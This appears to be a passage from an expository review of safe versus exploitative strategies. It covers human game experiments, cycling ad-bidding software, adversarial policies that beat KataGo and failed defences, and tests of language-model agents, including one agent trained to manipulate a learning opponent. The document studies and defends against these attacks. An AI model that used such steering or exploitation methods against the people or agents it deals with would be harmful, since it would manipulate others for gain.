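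A designer can also model how drivers react to one another. Bahati and colleagues replaced the hostile rear driver with a standard model of a driver who slows down as the gap closes. The adversary could then choose only that driver's reaction time, and the analysis found safe states again. *Negotiation-Aware Reachability-Based Safety Verification for Autonomous Driving in Interactive Scenarios* (2021) uses a model of how people interact to adjust the worst-case analysis during the drive. Both approaches give up protection against drivers who don't fit the model, such as one looking at his phone.

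*Safety with Agency* (2025) describes an approach that instead keeps the worst-case filter and lets the vehicle's planner predict when the filter will intervene. The planner can then choose a smoother route that doesn't trigger the filter, without weakening the guarantee. This can't help a car caught between two hostile drivers, because no route would be safe.

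## How people and bidding software behave

A designer who assumes something milder than the worst case about other agents needs evidence of how they behave. In games like Tennenholtz's, the main question is whether real opponents play the equilibrium, because his case for a guarantee depends partly on their not doing so. Laboratory experiments and records of early online auctions suggest that they often don't. But a bolder strategy gains more from some of their departures from equilibrium than a safe one does.

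### Games in which safe play costs nothing

Unprofitable games are a clean test of whether people choose the safety-level strategy or the equilibrium strategy, because the safety-level strategy guarantees the equilibrium payoff. In *An experimental investigation of unprofitable games*, Morgan and Sefton (2002) had people play two such games that differed in how risky the equilibrium strategy was. Neither strategy accounted for more than 53% of choices in either game, where random choice among the three actions would have put a third on each.

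These results only partly support Aumann's view. As he suspected, people often didn't use their equilibrium strategies, but they didn't reliably play safe either. The tension between the two strategies persisted throughout the experiment, and how well one described play compared with the other depended on how risky the equilibrium strategy was. Since close to half of all choices, or more, departed from equilibrium, subjects who used the equilibrium strategy couldn't count on earning the equilibrium payoff.

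Gaunersdorfer and Hofbauer (2025), in *Learning in unprofitable games*, suggest a reason why experience didn't lead players to settle on either the equilibrium or the safety-level strategy. They analysed mathematically how learning players behave in a class of unprofitable games where each player has three actions, and found that neither the pure equilibrium nor the pure safety-level strategy is a stable resting point. In some cases play approaches a mixed equilibrium, and in others it moves away from one or circles around it.

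People may also fail to play an equilibrium mix because they are bad at choosing randomly. Noussair and Willinger (2011), in *Mixed strategies in an unprofitable game*, removed this difficulty by letting subjects set the probabilities themselves. The subjects' choices still differed greatly from both the equilibrium and the safety-level strategy. Quantal response equilibrium, in which players make mistakes but pick better actions more often, predicted the average choices well.

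### A computer that never leaves equilibrium

When two people fail to reach an equilibrium, each may be responding sensibly to the other's mistakes. In *Man versus Nash*, Shachat, Swarthout and Wei (2011) ruled out this possibility by having 60 students play against a computer that followed its equilibrium strategy. Each student played one game for 200 rounds, the first 23 against another student and the rest against the computer. The researchers concealed the switch because people may behave differently towards a machine.

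Half of the students played a zero-sum game in which a pursuer tries to match an evader. The pursuer wins 1 from the evader if both go left, 2 if both go right and nothing otherwise. In equilibrium, both go left two-thirds of the time, and the pursuer expects 0.67 per round. The other students played this unprofitable game:

| | Column player gambles | Column player plays safe |
|---|---|---|
| **Row player gambles** | 2, 0 | 0, 1 |
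| **Row player plays safe** | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

Playing safe always earns 1. In equilibrium, both players gamble half the time and also earn 1 on average, but that mix guarantees only 0.5. The next table shows how the students behaved over the last 100 rounds, with averages calculated from the results Shachat and colleagues report for each student.

| Role | Action counted | Equilibrium rate | Average rate | Students significantly off the equilibrium rate |
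|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pursuer | Left | 67% | 59% | 6 of 15 |
| Evader | Left | 67% | 41% | 14 of 15 |
| Row player | Gamble | 50% | 46% | 11 of 15 |
| Column player | Gamble | 50% | 28% | 10 of 15 |

Many students were cautious in the unprofitable game. Of the 30, 16 gambled significantly less than half the time, and one column player never gambled in the last 100 rounds. But five row players gambled significantly more than half the time.

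Many students were also predictable from one round to the next. Of the 60, 26 did not order their choices randomly, and 22 of these tended to repeat the same action for too long. Shachat and colleagues fitted a statistical model in which students occasionally switch between a few fixed strategies. The model predicts that, in the long run, evaders toss a fair coin 54% of the time, repeat a single action 36% of the time and use the equilibrium mix only 10% of the time. Shachat, Swarthout and Wei (2014), in *A hidden Markov model for the detection of pure and mixed strategy*, also found that people mix, but that their strategies change over time.

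The model's results are more favorable to equilibrium in the unprofitable game. In one of the two roles, the share of students using the equilibrium mix rose from under 60% to over 80%. However, that mix is a fair coin toss, which students might also use if they saw no difference between the actions.

Shachat and Swarthout (2008), in *How do people play against Nash opponents in games*, concluded from the same experiment that auditors are likely to misjudge how often to inspect, and that competing firms are likely to mix their prices badly and can be exploited. The experiment is weak evidence for this because the students faced an opponent that kept to the equilibrium. Against such an opponent, every mix of the two actions earns the same on average, so the students had no financial reason to find the right proportions, whereas an auditor has a reason to change when clients start cheating.

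The stakes were also small. In the unprofitable game, a student who always played safe against the computer earned $17.70 over 177 rounds. One who always gambled could expect the same amount, give or take about $1.33. A mild dislike of risk would be enough to make someone play safe, and a little boredom could make someone gamble.

### What each rule would have earned

The averages let us calculate how an agent would have done against these students if they had behaved towards it as they did towards the computer. The payoffs per round in the unprofitable game are as follows.

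| Agent's rule | As row player, against the column students | As column player, against the row students |
|---|---|---|
| Always play safe | 1 | 1 |
| Equilibrium mix | 0.78 | 1.04 |
| Always gamble | 0.56 | 1.07 |

A row player gains by gambling only when the column player gambles too. Students in the column role rarely did, so playing safe is the best of the three rules for a row player. A column player gains by gambling when the row player plays safe. Students in the row role did so slightly more than half the time, so a column player would have done a little better by gambling.

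In the zero-sum game, safe play gives up much more. A pursuer using the safety-level strategy, which is also its equilibrium strategy, would have earned 0.67 per round against the student evaders. The evaders went right so often that a pursuer who always went right would have earned 1.19. The student pursuers played much closer to equilibrium, so an evader who always went left would have reduced its loss only from 0.67 to 0.59.

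An opponent's failure to play the equilibrium doesn't by itself make the safety-level strategy the best reply. The agent also has to know which way the opponent errs, and whether the opponent will keep erring that way once the agent starts profiting from it.

### Whether people find an opening

People do respond to errors if the errors are large enough. In *Do We Detect and Exploit Mixed Strategy Play by Opponents?* (Shachat and Swarthout, 2003), 102 students each played 200 rounds of the same pursuit game against a computer that went left at a fixed rate, which varied from 19% to 91% between students. The students knew they would face the same decision maker throughout, but not that it was a computer or how it chose.

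By the last 100 rounds, about two-thirds of the students had moved significantly towards the best reply. Most of them profited when the computer was more than 15 percentage points away from the equilibrium rate. Every pursuer moved towards the best reply when the computer went left more than 80% or less than 50% of the time. Every evader did so when the computer went left more than 80% of the time, but evaders were less consistent when its rate was between 35% and the equilibrium rate.

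Pursuers could gain little by exploiting smaller errors. Against a computer that went left 75% of the time, a pursuer could raise its expected payoff from 0.67 to 0.75, a gain of less than a cent per round. If the computer went left 27% of the time, the pursuer could expect 1.46 by always going right, a gain of about 8 cents per round.

These results make it doubtful that a pursuer could have earned 1.19 by always going right. An evader who noticed and switched to always going left would have reduced that payoff to zero. People who don't mix correctly to protect themselves may still punish an agent that abandons its own safe mix, so an agent that wants to exploit them needs to limit its losses. However, the computer in this experiment never changed its strategy, so its weakness was easier to find than an adaptive opponent's would be.

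In *Cognitive load and mixed strategies*, Duffy, Naddeo and colleagues (2016) had 130 subjects play the evader in a similar game, with 50 rounds against a naive program and 50 against an exploitative one. One naive program tossed a fair coin and the other repeated a three-step pattern. The exploitative programs looked for habits in the subject's recent choices, but after five rounds of equilibrium play they acted on what they found only half the time. The subjects knew that they were playing a computer, and that some programs could be exploited and others would try to exploit them.

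The equilibrium mix would have earned 0.67 points per round against any of these programs. The subjects averaged 0.73, slightly more than they could have guaranteed, even though they chose the action with the higher payoff 56% of the time when the equilibrium rate was 33%. They still missed most of the available gain. If the two naive programs were equally common, a player who recognised them at once and otherwise kept to the equilibrium mix would have averaged about 0.92. The 0.73 combines both types of opponent, so it doesn't show how many points the subjects lost to the exploitative programs.

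Lack of attention doesn't seem to explain the subjects' errors. Subjects had to memorise a number before each round, and those remembering six digits earned more than those remembering one, although subjects improved faster with only one digit to remember. Experience may matter more, since Duffy and colleagues report that people who regularly have to be unpredictable in their work or sport mostly mix closer to equilibrium there than students do in the laboratory.

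### Bidding software that moved in cycles

Automated bidders in early search advertising made a different kind of error. Overture, which Yahoo later bought, sold advertising slots next to search results and charged advertisers the amount they bid for each click. Some advertisers used software that raised a bid one cent at a time to reach the highest slot they could afford, and lowered it whenever they could keep their slot for less.

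Ostrovsky and Edelman, in *Strategic Bidder Behavior in Sponsored Search Auctions*, illustrate the result with two advertisers who value a click at $0.80 and $0.60. Their programs outbid each other by a cent at a time until the price passes $0.60. The second advertiser's program then can't afford the top slot, so it drops its bid to the minimum, say $0.05. The first program lowers its bid to $0.06, and the two start outbidding each other again. Ostrovsky and Edelman examined every bid in 1,000 of Overture's largest keyword markets from June 2002 to June 2003, and found this sawtooth pattern for most keywords and most of the period.

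The software went wrong by bidding for position instead of profit. Ostrovsky and Edelman use an estimate that the second slot gets 77.7% as many clicks as the first. At that rate, once the top slot's price passes $0.17, the advertiser with the $0.60 valuation would earn more in the second slot at $0.05. Its program still raises its bid to $0.60, a price at which the advertiser earns nothing from a click.

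In this example, the safety-level strategy is to always bid the minimum, because an advertiser with one rival is guaranteed at least the second slot. Suppose the bids stay at each step of the climb for the same length of time, so they average about $0.33. The table shows each advertiser's profit over a period in which the top slot gets 100 clicks.

| | Values a click at $0.80 | Values a click at $0.60 |
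|---|---|---|
| Both programs cycle | About $42 | About $24 |
| Always bids the minimum, whatever the rival does | At least $58 | At least $43 |

Safe bidding does so well here because there are two slots and two advertisers. With ten advertisers, the minimum bid might win only the tenth slot, which gets 7.8% as many clicks as the first.

A program that reacts predictably also reveals information. In a first-price auction, a bidder has good reason to hide its valuation, but a rival could find this software's limit by raising its own bid until the software stopped outbidding it. The rival would then know the lowest bid that would keep the top slot.

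Cycling can reduce the seller's revenue. With a single slot, a price that climbs steadily from $0.05 to $0.60 averages about $0.33, while a second-price auction with truthful bids would bring in $0.60. Ostrovsky and Edelman studied the effect in real markets by comparing Overture's revenue with what a Vickrey auction would have earned. They estimate that this auction would have raised 7–9% more for keywords with at least ten bidders on average, but less for most keywords. The ratio of Vickrey revenue to actual revenue averaged 0.66 across all keywords.

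Ostrovsky and Edelman call these estimates lower bounds because they used each advertiser's highest bid of the week as its valuation, and the true valuation may have been higher. They assume that everyone would bid truthfully under the new rules and that nobody bids above its valuation. Because of the second assumption, these data can't show whether rivals meet that condition of Tennenholtz's guarantee in practice.

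Changing the auction rules may not have ended the cycles. By 2005, Google and Yahoo used auctions based on second prices. That spring, Ostrovsky and Edelman recorded the rankings for ten search terms about every seven minutes for nearly two weeks. On both sites, the top advertiser typically kept its place for 14 minutes, although Travelocity held the top slot for "car rent" on Yahoo throughout. Ostrovsky and Edelman couldn't see the bids, so some of the changes may have had technical causes. But for "arthritis" on Google, one advertiser repeatedly retook the top slot within minutes while its rival responded much more slowly, which is consistent with a fast program competing against a slow one or a person.

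## Experiments that search for weaknesses in trained agents

Duffy and colleagues' exploitative programs looked for habits in people's play, but they had only 50 rounds to find them. Researchers can search much more thoroughly for weaknesses in a trained AI agent, because the agent is a program. They can freeze it, play millions of games against it, and train a second program solely to beat it.

The attacker's average winnings are only a lower bound on the agent's exploitability, as with the attacks on poker programs. Suppose a win at the board game Go is worth 1 and a loss −1, and the players draw colours at random. Neither side has an advantage, so the value of the game is 0. An attacker that wins 97% of its games averages 0.94, so the agent's exploitability is at least 0.94 out of a possible 1. An attacker that wins 42% adds nothing to the bound, because a copy of the agent would win half.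 Its wins can still reveal a flaw in the agent if the attacker is a weak player by every other measure.

If an attacker loses all 50 of its games, we can be fairly confident that it wins less than about 6% of the time, but another attacker might still win every game.

### A weak player that beats a superhuman program

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned by playing against itself. Self-play might remove a program's weaknesses, since a copy that found one would win games by exploiting it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested this by training attackers against fixed versions of KataGo. The attackers could make only legal moves, but they could run KataGo's neural network on any position to predict its replies. They trained first against early, weaker versions and moved on to stronger ones as they improved.

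The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. Training the attacker took 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to end the game when the scoring rules favoured the attacker. After Wang and colleagues added a rule that prevented this, KataGo won all 1,000 games against the same attacker.

The repaired program would have looked safe without further testing, but the researchers trained a second attacker against it, using about 14% of KataGo's training budget, and found an unrelated weakness. KataGo misjudges large groups of its own stones that form a ring, and lets the attacker capture them. The program typically rates its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the group.

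The table shows how the second attacker did against KataGo without the added rule. Visits are roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| No search | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

The last two figures come from only 50 games each. More search helps KataGo, but ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, and Wang and colleagues estimate that 4,096 visits already make KataGo much stronger than any human.

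Both attackers beat KataGo, which beats professionals, but they lose to human amateurs, so no ranking by general strength can describe all of these results. A program's rating averages its results against the opponents it usually meets, while its exploitability depends on the opponent that does best against it.

People can use the weakness too. A Go expert on the team studied the attacker's games and then, without help from a computer, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would practically never lose. Without retraining, the attacker also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Someone who can't access a program may therefore be able to practise on a similar one.

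### Defences that stop only the attacks they have met

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting a small fraction of its training games from positions that contained the ring weakness. By the following May, the original attacker lost all 50 games in one test against the new version. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of 400 games against that version at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different form of the same trick.

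In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence on later versions of KataGo and tried two other defences. In each case they trained new attackers against the finished program.

| Defence | Defender's visits | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Extra training positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| The same version, a second attacker | 4,096 | 65% |
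| Extra training positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| The same program, a second attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| A different type of neural network | 65,536 | 78% |

The attacker that won 91% of its games used a new method, inducing KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit and then using a rule against repeating positions to profit from the mistake. The developer added examples of both December attacks to KataGo's training, but a third attacker still won most of its games against the May 2024 version, again using a ring, but a larger and longer one.

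In each round of the nine-round defence, Tseng and colleagues trained the defender against the latest attacker and then trained the attacker against the improved defender. With enough search, the final defender lost only a few percent of its games to the attackers it had trained against. But the ninth attacker, trained after the last round of defence, won 42% of games against it at 65,536 visits, and its training used about a quarter as much computing as the defender's.

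A separately trained attacker, using less than 5% of the defender's computing, won 81% of games against this defender at 512 visits. At 4,096 visits it won 4%, and further training didn't help. The ninth attacker won ten times as often as that, even though the same defender had 16 times as much search. A researcher who had tried only the separately trained attacker could have wrongly concluded that a moderate amount of search made the defender nearly safe.

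The third defence replaced the convolutional network used in most strong Go programs. Convolutional networks combine information from small neighbourhoods of the board, and KataGo's developer had suggested that they might therefore fail to judge large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. It reached a professional level but had the same weakness. The researchers now suspect that self-play is the cause, because an opponent that chooses moves in exactly the same way never exposes some mistakes. The experiment doesn't establish this, since a deeper transformer or another design might still avoid the problem.

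The defences increased the amount of computing needed for an attack. Training against a known attack also took little computing. In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them, so a faster way to find varied attacks might eventually produce a robust program. Until then, a designer can measure how much computing the known attacks needed but can't rule out a new attack that needs less.

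### Go programs since 2025

Researchers have been trying to find agents' weaknesses with less computation. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which searches for situations in which an agent makes serious mistakes, without training an attacker. MADRID works with any kind of agent, but finding these situations doesn't show whether an opponent could bring them about.

*A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still cites the attacks on KataGo as evidence that programs trained by self-play have flaws. KataGo has since adopted transformers. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports significantly stronger play and fewer misreadings of complicated fights. The ring weakness may remain despite these improvements, because Tseng and colleagues found it in a transformer,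 and KataGo was already superhuman when the first attackers beat it.

In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone head start. KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. According to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese news report, Shin had said beforehand that he would avoid fights and secure territory, and he won the deciding game by 11.5 points. He won by playing Go well, and even he needed two stones, whereas the expert on Wang's team who used the ring weakness had won while giving KataGo nine. That eleven-stone gap is enormous, though the comparison is rough because the two faced different versions of KataGo.

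### Language models that meet copies of themselves

Go is zero-sum, so a player who loses to an attacker has played badly. Language-model agents also meet in situations where both sides can gain, and most tests of these agents don't use an attacker. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers on 1,535 stories about high-stakes decisions. In one story, a defence minister must decide whether to accept verifiable limits on autonomous weapons while a rival state makes the same choice. GPT-5.1 wrote the stories from a list of known AI risks, and each follows the structure of a simple game such as the Prisoner's Dilemma or Chicken.

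Each model played both sides without communicating, and Cobben and colleagues found that the two choices gave the highest total payoff in 61% of cases. The table shows some of the models.

| Model | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | All games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 98% | 92% | 87% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77% | 71% | 72% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 91% | 63% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9% | 79% | 46% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 54% | 35% |

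A high score here doesn't show that a model protects its user. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the safety-level strategy is to defect, and a model that always cooperates guarantees itself only the worst payoff in the game. Claude 4.5 Opus does well because its opponent is a copy of itself, which also cooperates. When Cobben and colleagues paired different models, the average score fell by 6 points, and the most cooperative models took most of the loss. An opponent trained to exploit them could presumably do much more damage, but the study didn't include one.

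General ability didn't predict the scores. Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, cooperated far more often than Gemini 3 Pro. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the individual figures may not apply to their successors.

The wording of the stories mattered almost as much as the payoffs. When Cobben and colleagues added explicit numbers to the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken stories, equilibrium play rose by 7.7 points and choices that maximised the total payoff fell by 10.6. When they presented the Prisoner's Dilemma as numbers alone, the models defected about 91% of the time. A designer therefore can't predict how a model will behave in a real negotiation just by watching it play an abstract game with the same payoffs.

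### What words can do that a payoff table omits

Cobben and colleagues also added messages between the parties, contracts, penalties, payments or a trusted mediator to the stories. Each of the five raised the average score across the six models they tested, and the mediator raised it by 31 points. The mediator plays the same role as the trusted third party in the provider game.

Chicken was an exception. With no communication, the models crashed in 6% of cases. Messages raised this to 26% and contracts to 38%, because models often went straight after reading that the other side would swerve. This reasoning was correct, since going straight is the best reply to someone who swerves, but the models crashed when both sides reasoned this way.

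Swerving is the safety-level strategy in Chicken. A message doesn't change the payoffs, so it can't make swerving less safe, but it can persuade an agent not to swerve. Someone who analyzed only the payoff table would miss this way a crash could happen. The experiment probably understates what a skilled opponent could do with language, because the researchers wrote the text in advance and no model was trying to mislead another.

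### Choosing a model against an opponent that also chooses

A company that uses language-model agents can choose which model negotiates for it. In *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026) first had ten open-weight models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, play one another in five games, 300 times per pairing. The opponents were ordinary fixed models, so these results measure performance against those particular opponents.

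In Chicken, the models that played safe scored best. The 3-billion-parameter and 30-billion-parameter versions of IBM's Granite never went straight, and scored 87.5 and 87.3 on a scale of 0 to 100. The 8-billion-parameter version went straight 96% of the time and scored 69.6. Enough of the other models were also aggressive that going straight led to worse results than swerving.

In a game between two firms that choose how much to produce, holding back output hurt a model's score. Most of the three Granite models did so to keep the price up, and the three scored between 8 and 26, while the more aggressive Llama 3.3 70B scored 49. Across the five games, the correlation between a model's size and its score was only 0.37. In second-price auctions, the smallest Granite model had the highest average because it always bid its true value, although its lead over Llama 3.3 70B was within the margin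 of error.

Mammadli and colleagues then let programs choose a new model in every round, based on past results, while the opponent did the same without revealing its choices. They tested this only in the production game. The best program averaged 47 and used Thompson sampling, which picks each model about as often as it is likely to be the best, given past results. Two variants that gave more weight to recent rounds averaged 33 and 28, and EXP3, an algorithm designed for hostile environments, averaged 22.

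This result is weak evidence against caution, because EXP3's guarantee is very weak over such a short match. With ten models and 300 rounds worth at most 1 point each, the standard bound allows EXP3 to finish about 218 points behind the best single model. Over 30,000 rounds, the same bound would be only about 0.07 points per round. The opponents were also pursuing their own profit, with no special interest in exploiting EXP3, so the experiment didn't test the protection that EXP3 offers.

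Each pairing of these programs ran only once, for 300 rounds. Mammadli and colleagues estimate that in the fixed-model games it took about 150 repetitions to find most of the detectable differences, so the order of the closer competitors is uncertain. The models could communicate only through their moves. Mammadli and colleagues acknowledge that this understates both the models' ability to persuade and the risks of using them.

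### An opponent trained to steer a learner

An attacker can do more against an agent that keeps learning, because it can influence what the agent learns. Deng, Schneider and Sivan had proved this for no-regret learners. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, tested the idea with two copies of Google's Gemma 2, a small language model with 2 billion parameters.

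One copy, the learner, adjusted its behaviour after every 20 rounds to earn more against the play it had just seen. The other, the shaper, adjusted only after 100 rounds, and its training rewarded its total payoff over all 100. The shaper also received a running count of past outcomes. It could therefore learn that accepting a lower payoff now would change the learner's behaviour in a way that raised the shaper's payoff later. After training, each pair played 100 games. The table compares the average payoffs per round with those of two ordinary learners.

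| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Learner facing the shaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | About 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the shaper cooperated often at first. It then cut back sharply, but still cooperated enough to stop the learner from defecting. Finally, it slowly reduced its cooperation until it was taking almost everything. The results were similar whether the learner started out more cooperative or less. Giving an ordinary learner a fuller record of the game did not produce the same effect.

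The learner got much less than it could have guaranteed itself in two of the games. It could have guaranteed 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma by always defecting, and 0 in matching pennies by tossing a coin. Unlike a low-regret rule, the standard training method that Garcia Segura and colleagues used doesn't rule out such losses in a long match. A simple safeguard like Powers and Shoham's, which returns to the safety-level strategy when the average payoff drops too low, would have prevented most of the losses in both games. It would have changed nothing in Chicken, because the learner was already getting about what it could guarantee.

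Shaping can also help both sides. In a game where two hunters do best by cooperating, but one who cooperates alone risks going hungry, ordinary learners averaged a payoff of 1.30 each. A shaper raised this to 3.96 each.

These experiments used one small model, and every move was a single symbol, so the shaper could not threaten, promise or explain. The attack also works only against an opponent that keeps training on its encounters. A deployed model with fixed weights can't be retrained in this way, although what it reads during a conversation can still change its behaviour.

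### Training an agent against a pool of exploiters

If attackers can find weaknesses, a developer can include them in training. Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda (2026), in *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies*, trained two language models, Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen 3.5-4B, to maximise

u − λₑe − λ_c c − λₓx,

where u is the agent's average payoff against ordinary opponents, e is the advantage that exploiters gain over it, c measures harmful collusion, x measures harm to others, and the λs are weights. The exploiters are simple fixed rules, such as always defecting or demanding 8 of the 10 units in a negotiation. The models could reason in words before each move, but their opponents responded only to the moves.

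The table shows the exploiters' advantage before any training and after the full procedure. Lower is better.

| Game | Gemma 4 | Qwen 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.63 → 0.63 | 5.00 → 1.25 |
| Repeated auction | 0.15 → 0.02 | 0.04 → 0.13 |
| Negotiation over one item | 0 → 2.00 | 1.50 → 0 |
| Negotiation over several items | 0.06 → 0.14 | 0.78 → 2.03 |
| Kuhn poker | 0.21 → 0 | 0.71 → 0 |

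The advantage fell in five of the ten cases, stayed the same in one and rose in four. The main results look better because Arumugam and colleagues report each model on the version of the negotiation that suited it and use the best checkpoint from each run. For Qwen in Kuhn poker, the advantage was zero at step 75 but 0.85 by the end of training, which is worse than before training. The figures for Gemma in the Prisoner's Dilemma are doubtful because another table in the paper gives 0.70 instead of 0.63, though that table also shows no change.

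Before this training, both models had learned from example games played by expert strategies. In the figures Arumugam and colleagues report, these examples made the models easier to exploit in five of ten cases, although the researchers conclude that such examples do so consistently. The largest increase came in the negotiation over several items, where Gemma learned to concede too much and the exploiters' advantage rose from 0.06 to 6.03.

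It is also unclear whether the penalties had any effect. The training method compares several attempts at the same game and reinforces those that score above the average. If two attempts earn 3 and 1, they are 1 above and 1 below the average. Subtracting a penalty of 5 from both gives −2 and −4, which are still 1 above and 1 below their average. Arumugam and colleagues recognise this problem and say they solve it by calculating the exploiters' advantage separately for each attempt. But the algorithm in their paper calculates one penalty and subtracts it from every attempt, so the penalty would cancel out. If their code does the same, the improvements came from ordinary training for payoff. A comparison with an agent trained for payoff alone would have settled the question, but their results don't include one.

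Even a score of zero would mean only that these particular exploiters gained nothing on average. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that always plays paper beats a player who always plays rock and breaks even on average with one who mixes evenly, but it loses every game to a player who always plays scissors. In Kuhn poker, the pool consisted of an approximate equilibrium player and one who always bets. The game has only a dozen decision situations, so the researchers could have recorded how often the agent took each action in them and calculated its exploitability almost exactly, without guessing which exploiters to include.
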